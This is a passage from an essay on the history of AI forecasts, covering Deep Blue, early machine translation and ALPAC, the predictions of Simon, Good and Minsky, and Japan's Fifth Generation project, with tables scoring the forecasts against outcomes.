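Each *f* measures a feature of the position, such as the material on the board, the safety of the king or a rook's control of an open file, and each weight *w* sets how much that feature counts. Deep Blue had about 8,000 features. The team adjusted the weights with help from grandmasters, especially Joel Benjamin, and by comparing the machine's choices with moves from expert games. This tuning mattered as well as the speed, because a machine that searches deeply but misjudges the positions it reaches will choose moves that lead to bad ones.

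Deep Blue's method was almost nothing like human play. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a human player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, and Deep Blue considered more than a hundred million times as many. It won by counting out, which Dreyfus had thought hopeless for chess, and without the human-like selection that Simon and Newell had expected to make a champion possible. Papert had been right to ask about a computer with a million times the capacity.

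Bernstein's program of 1957 considered seven plausible moves at each of four half-moves, or 7⁴ = 2,401 final positions, in about eight minutes, which is roughly five positions a second. Deep Blue was some 20 million times faster, so speed doubled about every twenty months for forty years. This fits Kurzweil's view that cheap computing drives AI. However, nobody in 1957 knew that roughly 100 million positions a second would be enough, so Simon and Newell could not have worked out the date even from a perfect forecast of computer speeds.

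### Simon's defence

Simon lived to see Deep Blue win and did not disown the prediction. According to the short encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, he noted that he had been off by a factor of four, because it took forty years instead of ten. When the philosopher William Rapaport asked him about the prediction, Simon replied that his reasons were in the original article and had nothing to do with the Turing test (Simon 1998, *Citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

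He also disputed the view that Deep Blue had won by brute force. In Stewart's 1994 *OMNI INTERVIEW*, he had said that choosing a chess move takes "tremendous selectivity". *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, a commentary listed under Simon and Seirawan (1997), made a similar argument about Deep Blue. It stressed how much chess knowledge the IBM team had added between the two matches, and pointed out that the machine followed only about four or five branches per move.

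The point about knowledge is fair, since the 1997 machine did evaluate positions better than its predecessor. The branching figure is weaker support, because alpha-beta search alone gets close to five branches by using a logical shortcut, without assessing which parts of the board look interesting. Simon could reply that the shortcut was partly his, because he, Newell and Shaw had described an early form of it in 1958. But they had expected programs to become champions by thinking more like people, and the strongest chess programs of the next forty years mostly did not work that way.

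The factor of four is a more modest defence, and it would be useful if it held for other predictions. It fits the Robbins proof, which came after 39 years, but not psychology, where programs became common in research on thinking after about twenty years and never took over the rest of the field. Nobody could have known the factor in 1967, when the chess forecast had failed and the best program was still losing to amateurs.

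## Machine translation in three to five years

Almost four years before Simon's address, Léon Dostert of Georgetown University predicted that machine translation would take even less time than Simon later allowed for chess. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an IBM 701 computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Dostert, who had set up the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, ran the project with IBM, and his colleague Paul Garvin worked out the rules. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), called the result "an unqualified success".

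Dostert admitted that nobody could yet put a Russian book into a machine and get an English one out. But he predicted that in "five, perhaps three years", electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages" might well be achieved. That puts his deadline at January 1959. He didn't say which areas were important or how good the translations had to be.

Reporters disagreed about what would take three to five years. In the Christian Science Monitor, Kenny (1954) repeated the forecast from the press release. Plumb (1954) wrote in the New York Times that IBM would design a special translating machine, which should be ready in three to five years, when the Georgetown scholars expected to finish the linguistic work. In the New York Herald Tribune, Ubell (1954) reported that Dostert gave the same period for machines that could read printed text, so that nobody would have to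 punch it onto cards, and Newsweek (1954) reported the same. Dostert may have said all of this, but people who read different papers could have remembered different predictions.

### How the 701 translated a sentence

The operator, who knew no Russian, punched each sentence onto cards in Latin letters. The computer looked up the words in a dictionary of 250 whole words, stems and endings. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three number codes. One code determined which of six rules applied, and under these rules the program checked neighbouring entries for the other codes. Between them, the rules could swap two words, choose between two equivalents, leave a word out or insert one.

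The historian John Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, works through several of the sentences. One begins *vyelyichyina ugla*, "magnitude of angle":

1. The program finds *vyelyichyina*, which has one equivalent, "magnitude".
2. It splits *ugla* into the stem *ugl-*, which can mean "coal" or "angle", and the ending *-a*.
3. The stem's code, 121, makes the program check the next entry for 221 or 222. The ending carries 222, so the program picks the second meaning, "angle".
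4. The ending's own code, 131, makes the program look back for a 23. It finds none, so it translates the ending as "of" and puts it in front, giving "of angle".

The dictionary contained only the words needed for sentences that Dostert and Garvin had picked. Most of these sentences were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, for example "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". With more dictionary entries, the program could have translated other sentences of the same kind.

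For the dozen or so sentences on general subjects, which the newspapers preferred to quote, Garvin fitted the codes to each sentence. The verb *yavlyayetsya* had two equivalents, "appears" and "constitutes", and the program chose between them by checking the entry just before it. The name Vladimir carried the code for "appears", so the program produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". But Russian ordinarily uses the same verb to say "he is the director", and with this coding the program would have wrongly chosen "appears" in a sentence saying that Vladimir is the director.

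The sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Dostert nevertheless estimated that about a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical literature in general, but his own institute soon found that this was wrong. The demonstration brought Georgetown money from the CIA, initially about $400,000 over three years, and the enlarged team studied the 1954 coding for a few months before abandoning it. The rules used only nearby words to choose between only two meanings, so they were of very little use on text not selected to suit them.

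### The box in the pen

By 1958 about 150 people in the United States were working on machine translation, at a cost of about $1.5 million a year, according to a survey by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960). Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, was the first person to hold a research post in the field, at MIT in 1951. He had come to think that most of his colleagues were pursuing an impossible goal.

Bar-Hillel made the case in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), an appendix to the survey. He imagined a story in which a small boy, John, looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the enclosure without hesitation because they know a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that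 "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do this.

The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, thought that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring knowledge that isn't on the page. Macklovitch (1995) adds that besides knowing the sizes, the reader must reason that an object inside another has to be smaller.

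Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the knowledge. He thought this would require a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". A person who knows that there are eight chairs in a room knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and he knew of no serious proposal for a machine that would make the same inferences when a person would.

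He also explained why partial success was misleading. If the words of a twenty-word Russian sentence have two possible renderings each on average, the sentence has tens of thousands of possible versions. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each has reduced these to 3⁴ = 81. It has eliminated more than 99% of the versions and seems nearly finished, but the four remaining words are the ones its methods can't settle, and they may take many times the effort already spent.

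Bar-Hillel's criticism was narrow. He accepted that sentences like the one about the pen might be rare in scientific papers, and he wanted practical systems in which a person corrected the machine's output. His argument shows that a translator sometimes needs to know about the world. It gives much less support to the claim that no imaginable program could have that knowledge. That claim rests mainly on the fact that nobody in 1960 could say how to provide it.

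### What ALPAC found

In 1964, after about a decade of funding, the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation got the National Academy of Sciences to set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) compared the US Air Force's machine translation of Russian with the alternatives:

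| Service | Cost per 1,000 words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine, corrected by people | $36 | 109 days on average |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | Not given |
| Air Force contractors | $33 | 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 | 15 days for 50 pages |

The last service charged by the English word and the others by the Russian word. A text usually has more words in English than in Russian, so the real difference in price was somewhat smaller. But the $36 for machine translation left out overheads and the cost of the equipment.

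The committee also cited a test of how well people understood the translations. In physics, readers of uncorrected machine output were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When a person corrected the output, readers were 11% slower and their comprehension was 13% lower.

ALPAC also found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended money for computational linguistics as a science and for practical work to make human translation faster, cheaper and easier to evaluate, including with machine aids.

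To show how little progress there had been, the report printed recent output from four systems beside sentences from 1954, which were easier to read. In an article on space biology, the Georgetown system had translated the Russian term for guinea pigs, literally "sea piglets", as "the maritime piglets".

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw. The 1954 program handled only sentences its designers had prepared, while the four later systems, two of them still experimental, had to translate an article they had not been prepared for. He also objects that the committee considered only the US government's need to read Russian and ignored commerce and other languages. The report's figure of $20 million for ten years of spending included conferences, computer equipment and loosely related research, and he puts the true cost of American machine translation research nearer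 $12–13 million. Yet he agrees that the translations were poor and didn't seem to justify the money.

The report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, though Georgetown had already lost its money in 1963 and a project at the University of Texas continued until 1975. Work also went on in Europe and in Japan, where translation became a goal of a large national computing project in the 1980s.

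### When did the prediction come true?

Dostert's deadline passed without a system that ALPAC would have called useful. By 1963 Georgetown's system was in use at two nuclear research centres, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Euratom's laboratory in Italy. Its translations were rough, but many of the scientists who received them were content to have something quickly. If that counts as fulfilling Dostert's prediction, he was only about four years late.

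A stricter standard is text that needs little correction. Canada's Météo system met it in 1977, when it began translating weather forecasts from English into French every day. Like the chemistry sentences of 1954, the forecasts used a small vocabulary in predictable sentences, but they were real texts that people needed. Météo handled only one language pair, though, and Dostert had promised several languages. Peter Toma, a former member of the Georgetown project, founded Systran, which supplied broader systems to the US Air Force and the European Commission in the 1970s. In 1997 its software became available free on the web as Babel Fish.

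All of these systems used rules that people had written. Around 1990, researchers at IBM tried learning from existing translations instead. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

The first factor is the probability of *e* as English, and the second is the probability that a translator would turn *e* into *f*. The team estimated both from text, including the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both languages. Google launched a free statistical translation service in 2006. Ten years later it began switching to neural networks, which process the whole sentence before producing the translation piece by piece, and its translations became much more fluent.

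In March 2018 a team at Microsoft claimed that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as human translators did. Bilingual raters had found no statistically significant difference in quality between the system's sentences and those of professionals. Two groups reanalysed the output within months. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare whole articles instead of isolated sentences, and the translators preferred the human versions. Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out that half of the Chinese test material had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, which makes it easier to translate back. The human translators were still better on articles first written in Chinese.

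Results also depend on who judges the translations. In 2021, researchers at Google had professional translators mark every error in the output of leading systems. The human translations did clearly better, although less expert raters had ranked some of the systems as high or higher.

General-purpose language models have since overtaken most specialised systems. The organisers of WMT, the field's main annual contest, chose harder texts for 2025 because the old ones no longer distinguished the best systems well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest entries in most language pairs that human evaluators judged. Languages with little written material, such as Maasai, which was included in the 2025 contest, remain much harder.

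| Standard | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Rough text that specialists can work through | 1963 |
| Good text in one narrow field | 1977 |
| Free, rough translation of most subjects in several languages | 1997 |
| News sentences that raters score like a professional's | 2018 |
| Any document, as good as a professional's | Not yet |

Dostert's phrase "important functional areas of several languages" probably fits somewhere between the second and third rows, which makes his forecast about twenty to forty years too early. Multiplying his five years by Simon's factor of four gives 1974, which is close to the date for Météo but far too early for Babel Fish. Even without the last row, the dates in the table span 55 years, so the forecast can be judged nearly right or hopelessly wrong depending on which reasonable standard is used.

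### Was Bar-Hillel refuted?

A current language model can explain why John's box must be in a playpen. This is weak evidence against Bar-Hillel, because his example is famous and a model may have read the answer. The word "toy" also gives a clue that requires no knowledge of sizes. Better evidence comes from sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. In 2019 language models reached about 90% on a well-known set of these puzzles. Some of that success came from accidental clues in the wording, but models probably could not translate varied documents as well as they now do without something that works like knowledge of the world.

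Bar-Hillel seems to have been right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong that no program could have it. Language models picked up much of the content of his universal encyclopedia by learning to predict text, without anyone writing it out by hand. They can draw many of the simple inferences he thought were out of reach, though not reliably.

He had come closer to this in an earlier article, which said that fully automatic, highly accurate translation would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that improved by learning, or some combination of the two (Bar-Hillel 1953). Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that did well in the Turing test experiments, has 405 billion learned numbers of 16 bits each, or about 6.5 trillion bits. In 1953 he ruled out such machines only for the near future, but by 1962 he was predicting that automatic translation would "never approach"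 the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts (Bar-Hillel 1962). The 1953 forecast, which named what was missing and left the date open, has held up far better than the 1962 one.

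## Human-level machines within a generation

In the 1960s, while Bar-Hillel and his colleagues were arguing about a single skill, a few founders of AI predicted machines that could do almost everything people do. Writers on AI hype still quote these forecasts, usually as single sentences without the surrounding arguments.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". The sentence comes from "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", an essay that tried to describe the economy of 1985. He reprinted the essay in a 1965 book, so The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions gives the forecast a deadline of 1985 instead of 1980.

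Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, doubts that Simon was predicting human-level machines. In the same passage Simon says that employers will divide work by comparative advantage, and that people will keep the greatest advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services.

But comparative advantage doesn't require people to be better at anything. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or settle two complaints in an hour, while a clerk can process ten invoices or settle one complaint. The machine is better at both jobs, but each complaint takes it away from 50 invoices and takes the clerk away from only ten, so the employer should give the complaints to the clerk. Simon's context therefore softens his forecast about jobs but not his forecast about ability.

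The forecast about ability missed both deadlines, and no machine can yet do all the work of a plumber or a nurse. The forecast about jobs was much more accurate. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thought it had held up "remarkably well", because machines had taken over well-defined tasks while people kept those that need judgement or dexterity. That division is less clear now that language models do some of the flexible problem solving Simon left to people.

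In 1959, I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, giving a range of 1972 to 1989. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he gave a single year, 1978, and estimated the cost at between about $50 million and $5 billion. In 1965 he forecast an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines this as a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years, a wait of 24 years compared with the 20 he had predicted for the artificial brain in 1959.

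Good reasoned in 1962 that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but had spent only about a million years on humans. He concluded that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would then have to be bigger and cost many times more, and one equal to a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. He admitted that he might be wrong, and that people would then have to settle for machines that retrieved information, translated languages and wrote music and poetry very quickly but without much inspiration. This is a fair description of the first popular chatbots, although they arrived more than forty years after 1978.

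Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, was vaguer about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". In 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By then a computer could beat Kasparov at chess, but no program could hold an ordinary conversation for long. Arguably, his claim about "compartments of intellect" is nearly true today, about sixty years after he wrote it.

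| Forecast | Event | Date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980, or 1985 from the reprint | "Will be capable" | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines can tackle the hardest problems of science | 1978 | A guess that "may be wrong" | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | More probable than not | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | None beyond the range | Missed |
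| Minsky, 1961 | Machines surpass people in general intelligence | Within "our lifetime" | "May" | Not before he died in 2016 |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | About 1992–1997 | "Convinced" | Missed |

### Three to eight years

The shortest timetable attributed to Minsky may not be his. It appeared in "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", Brad Darrach's article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, published in Life magazine on 20 November 1970. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell jokes, and within months it would educate itself to the level of a genius. Darrach added that many other researchers thought this a little hopeful and said they would need 15 years.

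Minsky strongly denied the quotation when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser was still trying to find a copy of in 2016. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that Darrach had made the quotation up. He recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years of hard work. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky giving this estimate is from 1981, after the eight years had passed, so it is weak evidence of what he believed in 1970.

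There are better reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the robot Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed the robot could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said his team was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything. A forecast of three to eight years would also have been a large change from 1967, when Minsky had allowed a generation.

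Minsky was an optimist, so he could still have said something similar in conversation. The article is good evidence of what Life told its readers about AI, but the sentence Minsky published himself is a better basis for scoring him. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists the Life quotation among his falsified forecasts and doesn't mention that he denied it.

### One summer at Dartmouth

People also cite the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, as a failed prediction. McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote it in 1955. They wanted ten men to spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" if the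 right people worked together for a summer.

The organisers assumed that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, but they gave no date for it. For the summer they expected only an advance on at least one of the problems, although popular retellings turn the proposal into a promise to solve intelligence in that time. Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions "very wrong" because all the tasks turned out to be much harder than the organisers had claimed. That seems too harsh for the summer prediction, especially as the same critics found no excessive optimism in the full text.

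It is harder to say whether the workshop met its modest target, because nobody had defined "significant". Simon and Newell brought the Logic Theorist, the most impressive program there, but they had done most of the work on it elsewhere. Fifty years later McCarthy said the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was harder than the organisers had thought. It was still a much smaller disappointment than the forecasts of the 1960s.

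### Why the rest looked easy

The optimists had seen computers go from arithmetic to proofs, checkers and school algebra in about a decade. Clever people found these tasks difficult, so it seemed reasonable to expect that things everybody can do, such as following a conversation or crossing a room, would be even easier for computers. Some researchers also believed that all intelligent behaviour rested on a few principles, which they could find in chess and apply elsewhere. McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963. Hans Moravec later described its aim as building a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

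On this view, the remaining work was largely to build bigger machines and write better programs. Minsky said in 1961 that even an IBM 704, a mid-1950s computer, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone can do arithmetic about 2.9 million times faster than a 704.

Some of the evidence was also weaker than people thought. Good's example of a program outdoing its programmers was the proof about isosceles triangles, but according to Papert, no program had found that proof.

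### Search, knowledge and perception

The first obstacle was what AI researchers call the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a problem by trying combinations soon has too many to try. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, illustrated this with DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. An alcohol with 14 carbon atoms, 30 hydrogens and one oxygen has 38,322 possible structures. An ether with six more carbons, and the hydrogens to match, has 11,428,365, so each extra carbon multiplies the number by about 2.6. At that rate, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about seven more carbons in the same time.

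DENDRAL succeeded because its designers gave it rules of chemistry. For the larger molecule, these rules and one set of measurements reduced eleven million candidates to 22,366, and a second measurement left only one. The rules replaced most of the search, but they were of no use for chess or translation.

Michie's other example is McCarthy's puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. A program that tries one arrangement after another will take a very long time, and much longer on a larger board. A person can solve the puzzle by noticing that the missing corners are the same colour. Each domino covers one black and one white square, but 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, so the dominoes can't cover the board. The same argument applies to any board of even size. No program at the time could come up with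 this way of looking at the problem on its own.

Everyday knowledge was a bigger obstacle than chemistry, because nobody could list it. Michie borrowed two sentences from Terry Winograd of MIT. In both, city councilmen refuse some women a permit to demonstrate, in one because "they" feared violence and in the other because "they" advocated revolution. Readers take the first "they" to be the councilmen and the second to be the women. A program would need to know a good deal about politics to do the same. Bar-Hillel had raised the same objection to machine translation, but it applies to far more than translation.

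Perception and movement turned out to be harder than chess or proofs. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, quoted two MIT researchers who observed that people often don't know how they recognise a pattern, which left programmers with no rules to copy. Michie thought we underestimate such skills because we have practised them all our lives: "Every man is a Grandmaster at these tasks". He compared the computer that guided Apollo to the moon with a robot going to the tobacconist. Apollo's computer dealt with a world of simple equations, and its programmers had written routines for every likely situation. But the robot might meet a blocked staircase, a locked door or bad weather.

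The optimists were partly right about scale, since neural networks became much better once cheap computing let them learn from far more examples. But most of the confident forecasts of the 1960s came from people whose programs searched by rules rather than learned from data. Good, a partial exception, suggested in 1962 that programming might not be enough, and that the answer might be a machine with brain-like networks, trained like a baby by demonstration and reinforcement.

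### What 67 researchers expected

It is easy to assume that the whole field agreed with Simon and Minsky. Michie's article includes a poll from 1972 that suggests otherwise. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near AI, how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of a human adult. Muehlhauser gives the results as follows:

| Answer | Share | Implied date |
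|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992–2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, almost nobody expected such a system in under twenty years, so most of the first group presumably chose exactly twenty. A forecast of three to eight years would have been far outside the normal range.

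AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* pointed out, before the fifty years were up, that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet proved wrong. The respondents who said fifty years have since been proved wrong too, which means about 59% of all respondents were too optimistic. The largest group, who said more than fifty years, were right.

The poll is limited evidence about the famous forecasts. By 1972 Simon and Newell's chess deadline had passed and ALPAC had ended most American funding for machine translation, so the respondents may have been more hopeful ten years earlier. They didn't say how confident they were, and nobody seems to know how the pollsters chose them. Some may also have had reasons to sound cautious. At a meeting at Lake Como in June 1972, AI researchers claimed it was too early to discuss AI's effects on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*,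 a study of the meeting, attributes this claim partly to threats to their funding.

Some researchers in the early 1960s were doubtful, however. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who later chaired ALPAC, debated McCarthy and Minsky in 1961. When Minsky bet that an IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?" Shannon, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Most early papers on AI gave no dates at all. Armstrong and colleagues suggest, with Michie's poll as their only data point, that experts who choose to publish a forecast may differ from the rest of their field, which would explain why the record looks so uniformly overconfident.

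### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The two best-known attacks on AI came from outsiders. Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 paper for RAND covered much more than chess. He argued that people understand ambiguous sentences from their context and recognise objects by processes they aren't conscious of, and that programs following explicit rules could do neither. He also noticed that, in the field's short history, early success had repeatedly led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He expected the optimism of 1965 to end the same way.

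Progress in AI did stall, largely for the reasons Dreyfus gave. Muehlhauser had expected a bad paper from a philosopher trained on Heidegger, but was impressed. Dreyfus was wrong to conclude that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that researchers would eventually have to turn to non-digital ones. Language models, which run on digital chips, now handle ambiguity and context well. Muehlhauser says in Dreyfus's defence that he often used "digital computer" to mean one programmed with the methods of the time. That reasonably excuses some of the paper, but not its advice to give up digital machines.

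Shannon had made a similar point more carefully in 1961. He suggested that translation and pattern recognition might require a new type of computer, in which components worked in groups and no single component had an easily described function. Neural networks work much like this, although engineers ended up simulating them on conventional hardware.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to review the field. In his 1973 report, he approved of automation for particular industrial jobs and of computer models of the brain, but thought the work meant to connect them, mainly on general-purpose robots, had achieved very little. He blamed the combinatorial explosion. According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government relied on the report when it ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

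Lighthill was right that general-purpose robots had disappointed and that methods which worked on toy problems broke down on large ones. Michie, who debated him on television that year, described the same combinatorial explosion in his own article, but he saw controlling it as the AI researcher's craft, and his DENDRAL figures show that it could be controlled in a narrow field. Michie also wrote that a complete working model of an intelligent system, at the most primitive level, seemed "not very far off", which was too hopeful, since it took decades.

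Lighthill's larger mistake was to expect that engineering and the study of the brain would separate, and that work linking the two would produce little of value. Neural networks, which began as models of the brain, became the main tool for recognising speech and images and for translating text. Lighthill's report had less effect abroad than in Britain. In his history of the field, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of practical applications kept governments and industry funding the work.

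## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the promises of the 1980s

The most famous project of those boom years was Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched in 1982. It was a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge. Simon and Minsky had risked little more than embarrassment with their forecasts, but the Japanese project had a budget, an institute and a published plan.

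A committee at the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC) had spent two years preparing the Fifth Generation project. The committee expected the new computers to be in wide use in the 1990s, according to JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). People would talk to them in everyday language and show them pictures. The computers would store specialist knowledge, write programs from a description in ordinary words, and have abilities to learn, associate and infer "just like ours". In the summary it published the next year, JIPDEC (1982) said machine intelligence would improve enough to "approach that of a human being".

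The planners also specified that the finished machine should make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second and draw on a knowledge base of 100 to 1,000 gigabytes. Although the ALPAC report had ended most American funding for machine translation in 1966, they wanted a Japanese–English translator too, with a 100,000-word dictionary and 90% accuracy. That could mean 90% of words, which would allow about two mistakes in every twenty-word sentence, or 90% of sentences, which would have required a translator far better than anything available in 1982.

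### What the machines were to compute

The project adopted logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Here is a complete program in Prolog, the best-known language of this kind:

```
parent(ann, bob).
parent(bob, cal).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines mean that Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Cal. The third is the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Suppose a user asks whether Ann is Cal's grandparent.

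1. The computer matches the question to the rule, so it now has to find a Y who is Ann's child and Cal's parent.
2. It finds the first fact, which makes Y Bob.
3. It finds the second fact, which confirms that Bob is Cal's parent, and answers yes.

Each step is one logical inference. COMPUTE! (1983), a home-computer magazine, put the limit for the big computers of the day at 100,000 inferences per second, so the Japanese target was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster.

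The planners hoped to get most of this speed from parallel processing. If the program contained a million facts about parents, hundreds of processors could each search a share of them. But the third step needs the name that the second step finds, so some of the work has to wait. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which ran the project, designed a language called KL1 that treats the conditions of a rule as separate processes and makes a process wait when it needs another's result.

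KL1 also dropped Prolog's automatic backtracking. If Ann had two children and the first didn't lead to an answer, Prolog would go back and try the second. A KL1 process commits to one matching rule and discards the alternatives, so the programmer has to write any such search by hand. Committing to one rule made parallel computing much easier, but it removed some of the automatic reasoning that had made logic programming attractive.

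### What Japan got for ¥54 billion

ICOT built five models of its parallel inference machine. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, one had 512 processors and another 256, and the project cost about ¥54 billion over 11 years. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) converts this to $417 million and puts the staff at around 100 young engineers.

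The speed target is the easiest to score. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund credits the machines with 100 million inferences per second and the potential for more. That speed just reaches the bottom of the planned range. Readers who remembered only the magazines' figure of a "billion inferences per second" would call it a miss by a factor of ten.

| Goal | Plan | Result by 1992 |
|---|---|---|
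| Inference | 100 million to 1 billion per second | About 100 million |
| Knowledge base | 100 to 1,000 gigabytes | Database software, apparently with much less storage |
| Translation | 100,000 words, 90% accuracy | Left to other organisations |
| Speech | Input and output by voice | Left to other organisations |
| Conversation | In everyday language | Small experimental programs |
| Learning and association | "Just like ours" | Not achieved |

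The goals near the bottom of the table had no test attached, and they gradually disappeared from the project without anyone having to announce a failure. *Aim of the Project*, an outline from the end of the project, describes the purpose as combining knowledge processing with parallel processing through logic programming. ICOT had largely met that aim, but it was much narrower than the 1981 aim. A separate Japanese institute compiled dictionaries of well over 100,000 words, but they did not lead to a translator with anything close to general 90% accuracy.

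Fast inference didn't produce intelligent behaviour, because people still had to supply the knowledge. Extra speed also did little to overcome the combinatorial explosion that had held back earlier programs. Ordinary processors were improving so quickly that there was little reason to buy special machines for logic. ICOT's researchers later adapted KL1 to run on standard computers.

The project's defenders judged it as research. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that one logical framework could be used to design both machines and software. He also thought it had raised the standing of Japanese computer science, whose researchers were publishing abroad more than ever before. Tärnlund ranked ICOT's work among the best in the world. Both men specialised in logic and automated reasoning, so they were well qualified to judge the work but also likely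 to sympathise with the approach.

Some people add that the project was never meant to create a product. The 1981 report partly supports this claim, because it lists technological leadership and experience with new kinds of research organisation among the benefits. But the planners also expected multilingual translating machines in the 1990s and computers that would help care for an ageing population. The defence works for the aims that ICOT kept, but the planners' other promises weaken it.

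### Strategic Computing

The American government responded with its own programme, which was meant to produce a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, estimated that the first five years would cost $600 million. The programme ran for about a decade and cost roughly $1 billion.

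Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains why the plan named such specific applications. Robert Kahn, who led DARPA's computing research, thought technological development was too uncertain for this to make sense. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, knew it was uncertain but also knew Washington would want to hear what it was paying for. The dates in the plan therefore reflect more than the researchers' best guesses.

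They are at least easy to check. In an appendix to National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), the vehicle's targets appear alongside what it did:

| Terrain | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 km/h in 1985 | 3 km/h on average in 1985, 10 km/h in 1986 |
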